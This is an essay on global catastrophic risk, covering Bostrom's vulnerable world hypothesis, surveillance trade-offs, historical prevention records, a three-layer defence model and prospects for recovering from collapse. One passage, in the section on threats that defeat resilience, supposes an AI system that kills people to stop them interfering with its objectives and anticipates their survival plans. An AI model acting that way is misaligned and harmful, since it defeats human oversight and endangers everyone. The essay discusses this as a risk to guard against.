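In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a further reason to act early. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than caution.

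A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", anyone could instead make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could close physics departments, but somebody would leak or rediscover the method, and they could not remove all the glass and metal from the world. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today. Resilience would do little good, because the survivors could not safely rebuild their cities. Bostrom adds that even if they forgot how to make the bomb, a recovering civilisation would eventually rediscover it.

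Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

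He describes four ways in which devastation could come about:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals gain the means of mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every state |
| Powerful states gain strong reasons to attack | Nuclear forces that favour whoever strikes first | Global governance |
| Many people each do slight harm for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
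| A technology has a hidden and fatal effect | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody reckless follows |

Bostrom considers two milder remedies and finds them insufficient. He thinks halting all technological progress would be unrealistic and disastrous in itself, although he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The other remedy is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number is between one and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold band (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Halving the number of willing attackers would then make a difference only if the number required lay between the old total and the new one, which has about a 7.5% chance. Bostrom himself suggests that halving their number might cut the risk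 by 5% or 10%.

General protection would therefore require what Bostrom calls preventive policing and global governance. To show how far the policing might have to go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send police. Global governance would mean an institution, or a single dominant state, with the power to stop arms races and compel every country to police its own territory. One country that refused, even to protect its citizens' constitutional right to privacy, could leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom argues that much of this would have to exist in advance, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, and a surveillance system takes years to build.

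He also lists smaller steps governments could take, such as requiring background checks in some biological laboratories or letting a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that make it. These steps are much easier to adopt, but they protect only against dangers already identified.

### Control as a danger in itself

Bostrom sets out much of the case against his own remedies. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority punish unpopular ways of life. Even if one government built the system and left it switched off, a later one could turn it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology captured it, no rival state would remain to show a better way. This resembles the common-cause failures that defeat backups, because every country would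 depend on the same institution.

Advocates of prevention have reason to take this objection seriously, because Ord, one of their own, counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. He acknowledged to Fitch that institutions that assume humanity must never fail, "not even once", might overreach and damage humanity's potential in a different way. Turchin expects nearly every version of Plan A to end in global surveillance and some form of AI, but he rejects a totalitarian world government as a route to it, partly because nothing would correct that government's mistakes.

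Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but bring a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. The combined chance of disaster would fall only to about 7%. If the chance of tyranny were 9%, the combined chance would instead rise to about 11%, and surveillance would leave the world worse off, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. Nobody can estimate the real figures with confidence. Surveillance might also anger some people enough that they become attackers.

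Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used the system, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in a panic. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the safeguards lasting through changes of government. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

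### The record of prevention

Societies have already prevented some large harms without a world government or universal surveillance. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Doctors had had a vaccine since the 1790s, and they knew that the virus survived only in humans and usually caused an unmistakable rash. Health workers could therefore stop the virus by finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, without having to vaccinate everyone.

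The smallpox campaign is weaker evidence about preventing catastrophes that have never happened, because the disease had been killing people for centuries and health workers could improve their methods by trial and error. Its success also left the world less resilient to smallpox. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people alive today would have no immunity if the virus escaped from a laboratory or were used as a weapon.

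The Montreal Protocol is a better test of foresight. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments signed the treaty in 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were the cause of that loss. The early warning mattered because CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a long delay would have committed the world to much more damage. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of nearly all the gases the treaty originally covered has ended. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040, and over Antarctica some decades later.

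CFCs were an unusually manageable problem, however. A few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer members to comply. Even so, in 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery, but only because people were still measuring the air three decades after the treaty.

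Fossil fuels are far harder to replace, and prevention has done less well against global warming, though it has not failed completely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord wrote in early 2024 that emissions were heading for the lower part of the range climate scientists had considered, well below the path assumed in many of the direst forecasts. He attributed part of this improvement to humanity's response to the threat.

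Asteroids allow a longer warning than any other threat. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and reached that goal about 12 years later. None of those it found is expected to hit the Earth in the next century. The survey showed that the danger was smaller than people had thought, though it did not make an impact less likely. Finding an asteroid on a collision course this way would give people time to act.

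In September 2022 NASA tested a way to deflect an asteroid. Its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit of nearly 12 hours by about half an hour. The impact changed the asteroid's speed by less than three millimetres a second. Such small changes can be enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth if they come early. If an asteroid were slowed by two centimetres a second, then, ignoring the curve of its orbit, after ten years it would be about 6,300 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, which is roughly the radius of the Earth. After one year the difference would be only 630 kilometres.

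Deflection therefore depends on finding the asteroid years ahead, and the surveys are less complete for smaller asteroids. Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but by then astronomers had found only about 40%. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured some 1,500 people. Astronomers had not detected it because it approached from the direction of the sun.

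Nuclear arms control has the most mixed record. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Bostrom credits this partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation. It also helped that the plants that make bomb material are large enough for inspectors and satellites to watch. The two superpowers also reduced their forces, and the world's total fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. Smaller arsenals limit the damage a war could do, even if they do not make war less likely.

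But knowing about the danger was not enough to remove it. Bostrom notes that both superpowers recognized the threat of annihilation, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Some of that progress is now at risk. New START lapsed in February 2026 without a successor. Two years earlier, Ord thought that rising stockpiles were the most likely outcome. He also reported that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. The crisis of 1962 shows how much may have depended on chance, so the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle how well prevention has worked.

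These cases show that prevention can work, but the conditions were favourable. People had identified each danger and could monitor it. Smallpox and CFCs also had practical remedies that left few countries worse off, whereas a state that gives up nuclear weapons may feel less safe. The cases provide little evidence about preventing a danger that nobody has foreseen.

### Threats that defeat resilience

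Stockpiles and refuges work by keeping some people or supplies out of harm's reach. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three kinds of threat that could reach everyone despite this protection, each in a different way.

A threat may reach everywhere that people could live. If enough of a deadly toxin spread through the atmosphere, reserves in one country could not make up for losses in another, because every country would be losing people at once. Only a sealed refuge would help, and it would hold very few people. Preventing the release would be far better. But prevention doesn't always have the advantage against threats of this kind, since nobody can stop a burst of gamma rays from space.

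People may also carry the threat with them. A virus that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill could cross a border before the government knew to close it. To cause extinction directly, the virus would still have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and people in shelters. Isolation therefore has a fair chance of saving the species from a pandemic, but it does much less for the billions of people who live in connected societies.

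Resilience is weakest against an agent that deliberately pursues survivors. Unlike a volcanic eruption, human attackers could find out where refuges were and how long their supplies would last, and plan accordingly. Publishing a survival plan helps people use it in most disasters, but it would also help such attackers. Secrecy and variety might make some refuges harder to find, but it is safer to stop attackers before they gain the means to kill on a catastrophic scale.

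Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example of such an agent is an AI system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. It might anticipate plans for survival, which is a reason to prevent anyone from building or releasing it. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues in *Building global resilience to AI risks* that resilience is "likely to be more tractable than prevention", because companies and states are racing to build more advanced AI, while resilience can build on existing methods of crisis management. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that resilience is politically easier than pausing AI development or ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both may be right about the politics, but a measure that is easy to adopt can still fail against a very capable opponent.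 Founders Pledge also counts shutdown mechanisms and a ban on AI in nuclear weapons control as resilience, although these would work partly by stopping a catastrophe before it spread.

### What prevention has to achieve

Prevention has to keep working, because small yearly risks accumulate. Ord's goal is "existential security", which *What is existential security* explains as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.

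Success can make this harder by removing reminders of the danger. According to Ord, many people in biosecurity had expected the Covid-19 pandemic to bring a burst of spending on biological defence, followed by neglect. Instead, spending on future pandemics was disappointing from the start in Britain and even worse in the United States. He also mentions a hypothesis that the main public health bodies could once have managed such a crisis but lost their skills over decades of not needing them.

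Prevention also often needs every state to take part. One country with uncontrolled smallpox could have reinfected the others, and a single laboratory with poor safeguards could start a pandemic anywhere. Each government may also leave the costs to others. Bostrom adds that negotiations can take decades, during which a country that had agreed may back out. Stockpiles have an advantage here because one government can build a grain reserve on its own.

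The remaining difficulty is foresight, because even experts who look carefully can miss a danger. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists calculated that the explosion would equal 6 million tons of TNT, and certainly no more than 8 million. It reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one they made before the first nuclear test in 1945, about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

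## The case for spending on every layer of defence

If experts can misjudge the power of their own bomb by a factor of two and a half, they can also misjudge a treaty, an evacuation plan or a grain reserve. Advocates of layered defence want governments and donors to pay for several kinds of protection at once, so that a mistake about one is not fatal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They divide the path to extinction into three stages and ask when it makes sense to pay for a defence at each one.

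### Three barriers before extinction

In their model, a hazard must get past three layers of defence to kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming a global catastrophe, one severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, whether at once or after a failed recovery.

In the model, grain that a government stores for a nuclear winter counts as response if it keeps the death toll low enough that civilisation is never in danger, even though officials stored it years before the war. It counts as resilience only if it helps to save the species after response has failed. The same stockpile can do both, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list secure food production as resilience against an asteroid strike. Most writers would call the stockpile resilience in either case, so claims that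 the world spends too little on "resilience" mean little until people say which kind they have in mind.

Two hypothetical nuclear wars show why the stages need separate attention. In one, a faulty warning system leads a state to launch its missiles, and the resulting nuclear winter destroys harvests. In the other, a conventional war escalates until leaders deliberately use nuclear weapons. Some people survive but never regain their technology, and they die out in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. More reliable warning systems would help prevent the first war but not the second, which calls for diplomacy. Stored food would matter most after the first, and preserved tools and knowledge after the second.

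The opportunities to respond depend on how the harm grows. A large asteroid causes its worst damage almost immediately, so people can only prepare in advance. An epidemic spreads from case to case, so health workers have many opportunities to interrupt it. Early action achieves far more than late action because the growth is exponential. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise governments to keep response teams permanently ready and to make sure the crisis can't disable the plan. For example, instructions for a power cut shouldn't be stored only on a computer.

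### Dividing a budget between the layers

The model expresses the chance that a given hazard causes extinction within a set period, such as this century, as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If, for illustration, *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.01, the chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

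Halving any one of the three numbers halves the risk of extinction, to 0.05%. But the effect of cutting a number by half a percentage point depends heavily on its size. Cutting *c* from 20% to 19.5% reduces the risk by only 2.5%. The same cut to *g* reduces it by 1%, and the same cut to *e* halves it, because *e* starts at only 1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that funders should ask which of the three numbers they can halve the most times for the same money.

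Sometimes one layer is not worth spending on. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so *g* is close to 1, and nobody knows how to reduce it much. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids and to helping people survive an impact.

Where all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, diminishing returns favour a mix. Suppose the first halving of *c* costs $1 billion, the first halving of *g* or of *e* costs $4 billion, and each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the one before. A funder with $3 billion should spend it all on prevention, which buys two halvings and cuts the risk to a quarter. With $15 billion, prevention alone would buy four halvings and cut the risk to a sixteenth. But spending $7 billion on prevention and $4 billion on each of the other layers would buy five halvings and cut the risk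 to a thirty-second.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues limit their advice to large budgets because a small budget can run out while the cheapest layer is still the best use of money. The relevant budget is everyone's combined spending, so a single donor may do best by specialising in whichever layer others have underfunded, even if the world as a whole should fund all three.

The rule about halvings shows how to divide a budget, but not how large it should be. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that successful measures make each other less valuable. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point of risk. If a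 monitoring network had already halved the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe, the same research reform would still halve the remaining risk, but it would remove only a quarter of a point for the same price.

### Avoiding extinction or saving lives

The formula treats the layers as equally important because it measures only the risk of extinction. Suppose that the catastrophe in the example would kill 10 million people if the response succeeded, 2 billion if it became global and 8 billion if it ended in extinction. These figures are illustrative too. Multiplying each death toll by its probability gives the expected number of deaths:

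10% × 10 million + 9.9% × 2 billion + 0.1% × 8 billion = 207 million

The table compares four ways of reducing the danger.

| Improvement | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 207 million |
| Halve *c* (prevention) | 0.05% | 103.5 million |
| Halve *g* (response) | 0.05% | 104.5 million |
| Halve *e* (resilience in the model's sense) | 0.05% | 204 million |
| Halve the deaths in a global catastrophe that people survive | 0.1% | 108 million |

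Someone who cares only about extinction has no reason to prefer any one of the three halvings. But halving *c* cuts expected deaths in half, while halving *e* cuts them by less than 2%. Someone who wants to save lives should therefore pay more than 30 times as much to halve *c* as to halve *e*.

The formula leaves out the effect shown in the bottom row. A food plan that kept the death toll of a global catastrophe to 1 billion instead of 2 billion would prevent nearly as many deaths as halving the chance of catastrophe, yet it might not change *c*, *g* or *e* at all. The model therefore makes resilience in the ordinary sense look much less useful for saving lives than it is.

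Refuges are the opposite case, because they would save very few of the people now alive but might save the species. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend on refuges only as much as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

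In an online debate about the three-layer paper, a critic argued that prevention should get more money than response, and response more than resilience. The critic accepted that saving a life might matter more after a catastrophe, because a smaller population needs each survivor more. But the critic assumed that as catastrophes become more severe, their probability falls faster than the value of each life rises. On that assumption, money does more good in the early layers, which people need more often.

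Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper was only about extinction. He agreed that society has other aims, and that these should tilt its spending towards response and especially prevention. But he objected to the critic's assumption about probabilities, which made the largest catastrophes very unlikely almost by definition. The worst events might have a different cause, such as a powerful new technology, and so be more common than the frequency of smaller ones suggests. The critic answered that the deadliest wars have been rarer than even this assumption implies. That is fair evidence about wars, but there are no records of catastrophes that killed most of humanity, so the disagreement about the worst cases remains open. The two largely agreed on what a government should do, since both would give prevention more than an equal share.

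### Spreading money when nobody knows what works

Baum's 2015 paper argues that risk analysis suits poorly understood threats about as well as resilience does, and it rejects some writers' general preference for resilience in such cases. Risk analysis estimates the probability and size of losses and tries to reduce them. The paper considers threats that are unknown, hard to quantify, spread across whole systems, or unlikely but catastrophic. People nearly always have some information about them. During the Black Death, the Venetians knew nothing of bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading the disease and that many of them were dying. They quarantined incoming ships, which Baum counts as both risk management and resilience. When analysts overlook connected or unlikely dangers, he blames poor practice rather than risk analysis itself. His argument removes a reason for choosing one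 approach in advance, but it doesn't show that both deserve money in every case.

Kousky, Rostapshova and colleagues (2010), in *Responding to Threats of Climate Change Mega-Catastrophes*, argue more directly for spreading the money. They consider very unlikely but largely irreversible disasters, such as an ice sheet collapse that raises the sea by several metres, or local disasters that set each other off. They compare deep cuts in emissions with adaptation and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight).

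| | Deep emission cuts | Reflecting sunlight | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effect | Strong, but weaker against linked local disasters | Potentially strong if research makes it safe and reliable | Varies; emergency plans could help greatly against linked disasters |
| Cost | Potentially very high | Perhaps modest, but side effects could be expensive | Low for emergency plans, high for moving people |
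| If the danger differs from what people expected | Still works | Still works if countries cooperate; misuse adds new dangers | Sea walls may fail; emergency plans cope better |
| Ease of adjustment | Hard to speed up or reverse | Easy to vary, dangerous to stop | Easy for emergency plans, hard for sea walls |

Kousky and colleagues recommend putting at least some money into each of the three options, unless one is so poor that it should get nothing. No option is best on every count, any of them may fail, and each becomes more expensive as governments do more of it. They also suit different futures. If warming turned out to be moderate, geoengineering might not be worth its dangers, but if a catastrophe seemed close, it might be the only option that could act quickly enough.

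They advise against pursuing any of the three "full-bore" straight away. They would begin with research, limits on building in exposed places, and what they call circuit breakers, such as very large stocks of food, water and shelter that officials could send out before one disaster led to the next. They warn against "brittle" adaptation, which works only for the disaster its designers had in mind. Levees that draw people onto flood plains are one example.

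The comparison is now more than 15 years old, and its entry for the cost of emission cuts is the most outdated. Solar power costs roughly a tenth of what it did in 2010, so prevention deserves a larger share of spending than it seemed to then. Kousky and colleagues expected such changes and wanted governments to adjust their mix of strategies as they learned more.

### When one layer changes another

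The formula remains correct when the layers influence each other, because *g* and *e* are defined as the chances of failure once the earlier layers have failed. But the advice about halvings assumes that a funder can change one number without changing the other two. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model such interactions. They note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the search for a treatment, in which case a stronger response would weaken resilience. The same restrictions might also happen to hinder a terrorist group.

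Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is an example of one defence getting in the way of another. Forecasters had expected the levees to hold and the pumps to run, so that even a major hurricane would not flood the city badly. Kousky and colleagues describe how the storm cut power to the pumps. Even with power, nobody was there to operate them, because the operators had been evacuated with everyone else.

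An earlier shock can also disable the defences against a later one. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra planes there, and the crowding meant that pilots could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that two global catastrophes close together might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. For example, if a war interrupted geoengineering that reflected sunlight, the warming it had held back would return abruptly, and survivors would have to cope with both the war's effects and the warming.

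These links give governments a reason to look beyond the separate layers. A regional war may never threaten the species, but it can make cooperation harder and so weaken prevention, response and resilience together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, and leave open whether it is better to reduce them or to work on particular hazards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that layers which rely on the same institutions, infrastructure or information may fail together, as the generators at Fukushima did. Three layers run by a single ministry might give much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

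The same paper describes how prevention can look like a failure even when it reduces the total risk. If prevention mainly stops the catastrophes that people would have survived, the survival rate among those that still happen will fall. The paper is about AI, and it counts permanent collapse and loss of human control along with extinction, but the arithmetic applies to any set of hazards.

Suppose there is a 9% chance of a mild catastrophe, which would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which would have a 50% chance. If the two never happen together, the total risk of extinction is 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%, and humanity would survive about 94% of catastrophes. Now suppose better prevention cuts the chance of the mild one to 3%. The total risk of extinction falls to 0.53%, but humanity would survive only about 87% of the catastrophes that remain.

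A government that judged its resilience by the survival rate would conclude that its shelters and food plans had got worse, although they had not changed. The simple rule is also misleading in this example. The chance of a catastrophe fell by 60%, but the risk of extinction fell by only 10%, because *e* rose as *c* fell. To halve the risk, prevention would also have to make the severe catastrophe less likely. Calculating *c*, *g* and *e* separately for each hazard avoids most of this error, but it requires far more information than anyone has about rare events.

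### What each halving would cost

Even if the layers were independent, nobody knows how much it would cost to halve any of the three numbers. Shulman and Thornley are among the few who have tried to estimate the cost of reducing the risk. They propose a decade-long American programme of spending on safer laboratories, disease monitoring, nuclear arms control and AI safety, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They think it would cut the probability of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Using cautious assumptions about how much Americans value avoiding death, they calculate that this reduction would be worth at least $646 billion to the United States alone.

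The cost estimate has some basis in published budgets, but the estimate of the benefit is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence and suppose that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points, the programme would fail their cautious cost-benefit test. Their best guess is 0.5 percentage points, which would make the programme worth more than five times its cost. When estimates for a whole programme vary this much, ranking the layers of defence by cost-effectiveness is mostly guesswork.

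Some donors look instead for the layer that others have neglected. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* divides nuclear work into efforts that address the time before the first weapon explodes and those that address the aftermath, such as stopping a war from escalating or feeding survivors. A 2022 search of grant records suggested that work on the aftermath received at most a thirtieth of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues. That share may have changed since the MacArthur Foundation withdrew from the field. The figure also excludes government spending, and some governments plan for the aftermath of nuclear use.

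Founders Pledge recommends "robust diversification": combining strategies that are likely to fail under different conditions, and favouring those that would still help in the worst cases. It also treats the thirtyfold gap as a sign of where extra money might do most good. But an extra dollar for the aftermath would be worth 30 times as much only if both kinds of work responded to money in the same way and the returns fell in strict proportion to spending. Founders Pledge accepts that neglect alone is not a reason to fund something, since donors may have stayed away because the work is ineffective. It replies that nobody has shown the work to be ineffective, and that limiting a nuclear war might even be easier than preventing one. This is a good argument for funding research and trials, but a weaker one for moving most of the money.

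### Where the three positions part

People who accept the formula can still disagree about its numbers. Those who expect prevention to fail doubt that anyone can keep *c* low for long. Those who put prevention first think *c* can stay low, and that little can be saved once a global catastrophe has begun. Advocates of layered defence believe every stage still offers cheap improvements.

The largest unknown in *e* is whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an open question. They think that resilience may deserve much more money if recovery is unlikely, but that if even enormous destruction barely raises the chance of eventual extinction, funders should concentrate on threats that could get past resilience in other ways. Both *g* and the number of deaths depend on whether countries could feed their people without normal sunlight, and whether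 islands, closed borders and refuges would keep harm out. Past resilience planning in other fields offers some evidence of how much protection money can buy.

Preparing to survive a catastrophe might make governments less careful to avoid one. In the worked example, if a programme halved *e*, a rise in *c* from 20% to just 20.3% would return expected deaths to their old level. The risk of extinction would return to its old level only if *c* doubled to 40%.

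## Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Anyone who accepts this argument has a practical reason to ask whether the remaining 1% would recover, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours points out in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. A collapse is a vast but temporary loss if the survivors would almost certainly recover, but it could cost nearly as much of the future as extinction if they might well fail. Recovery here means the return of farming, industry and advanced technology, though not necessarily of today's institutions.

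Suppose this century has a 0.1% chance of an event that kills everyone directly and a 1% chance of a collapse that leaves survivors. If the survivors have a 97% chance of rebuilding civilisation, the possibility that they fail adds only 0.03 percentage points to the risk of losing the long-term future. If they have a 50% chance, it adds 0.5 points, five times the direct risk of extinction. In that case, people who care most about future generations would have good reason to prevent collapses as well as extinction, and to preserve the seeds, tools and knowledge that survivors would need.

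### How many survivors would be enough

Estimates of the minimum viable population, the smallest isolated group likely to last for many generations, run from 150 to 40,000 people. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) note in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that some researchers doubt that any fixed minimum exists. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the populations of both the Americas and Polynesia, which suggests that a few hundred could be enough in a favourable place. But in a damaged world, disease, a natural disaster or infighting could easily wipe out a group that small. Survivors must also live close enough together to have children, so a thousand people scattered among 50 distant bunkers would be 50 separate populations averaging 20 people each.

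In research for the Forethought Foundation in 2020, Luisa Rodriguez estimated the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. She adds that a smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but would not necessarily die out. For example, the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their population grew rapidly despite high rates of several genetic diseases.

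Rodriguez examined three catastrophes and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation:

| Deaths | Other damage | Survivors | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Major destruction and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Extensive destruction, a severe nuclear winter and biological weapons | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

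In each case she expects survivors to live at first on food and supplies left from before the collapse. In the mildest case these might last some survivors one to ten years, long enough to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how, because one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

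Her main argument is that scattered groups would not all fail together. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is:

0.99^800 ≈ 0.03%

If 8 million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out would be about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 people, the chance would be 45%, and with eight groups of a million it would be 92%. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups of that size would be so likely to die out.

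The weak point in Rodriguez's calculation is its assumption that the groups' fates are independent. She accepts that it underestimates the risk if they are linked. If there were a 5% chance of a disease or a change in climate that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. Survivors could also lack local knowledge. The more than 100 well-equipped explorers of the Franklin expedition died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had hunted for generations. Rodriguez answers that subsistence farmers already know how to live where they are. However, her estimates leave out the possibility of a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation, so they mainly cover surviving the collapse rather than rebuilding afterwards.

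### What past disasters and collapses show

Societies have recovered from terrible losses. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill takes encouragement from Europe's recovery after the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the 14th century. The population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague did little lasting harm to Europe's technology or economy. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and damaged 90% of the buildings. Some trains and water pumps were working within days, and the city regained its population in about a decade.

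Neither the Black Death nor the bombing of Hiroshima was a collapse of civilisation. The Black Death left fields, buildings and many governments in place, and the rest of Japan could help rebuild Hiroshima.

Records of collapsed states bear more directly on the question, but they are biased too. According to *The People's History of Collapse*, a discussion of the researcher Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, most studies rely on what emperors, nobles and the literate left behind, and these people had the most to lose. Kemp looks instead at how ordinary people fared. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Notre Dame (NDIAS's *EHUM Talk*, 2023), he concludes that collapses "have usually been a good thing for most people", although he expects that to change. In his example of the Western Roman Empire, cited in The Tyee's review of the book (2025), people ate better and grew taller after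 the empire fell. Some collapses brought violence and hunger, while others were almost tranquil, and the most notable change was mostly the absence of tax collectors.

Taller skeletons are evidence about living standards, but they don't show that collapse itself was good for people. When a disaster kills many people, each survivor has more land and may eat better as a result. Other signs of living standards in the former Western Empire, such as the quality of everyday pottery, got worse.

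Kemp himself does not think the pattern would hold today. In the interview *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he argues that past collapses were regional, whereas all societies now belong to a single economic system, so its collapse would be global and "disastrous for all". Roman peasants who stopped paying taxes still had farms, but most people in modern cities have neither land nor the ability to feed themselves from it. Baum likewise notes that other regions can help after a regional catastrophe, and that what could cause a failure so wide that nobody recovered is an open question.

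Historically, people have lost a state, a trading network or a third of their population and kept farming, and their descendants have often built large states again. But people in neighbouring regions kept crops, skills and books in use, so we can't tell from these cases how likely survivors would be to rebuild if every region collapsed at once.

### Restarting farming and industry

Farming would probably return if it were lost. Baum and colleagues think it might well survive the catastrophe, and they see only a small chance that people who lost it would never regain it. Survivors would have books, memories of how farming works, and crops improved by thousands of years of breeding. Some modern varieties depend on particular chemicals, but older ones would still yield far more than anything the first farmers had.

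However, recovery may require a suitable climate. Humans have probably had similar mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, but they took up farming only in the last 10,000 or so, when the climate was warm and unusually stable. Farming began in only one of the three warm periods between ice ages that these humans lived through, so perhaps only one in three is suitable, though three is a very small sample. Greenhouse gases already in the air could prolong the present warm period by tens of thousands of years or more, but a hotter world might be harder to farm. If survivors didn't restart farming quickly, their descendants might have to wait for better conditions.

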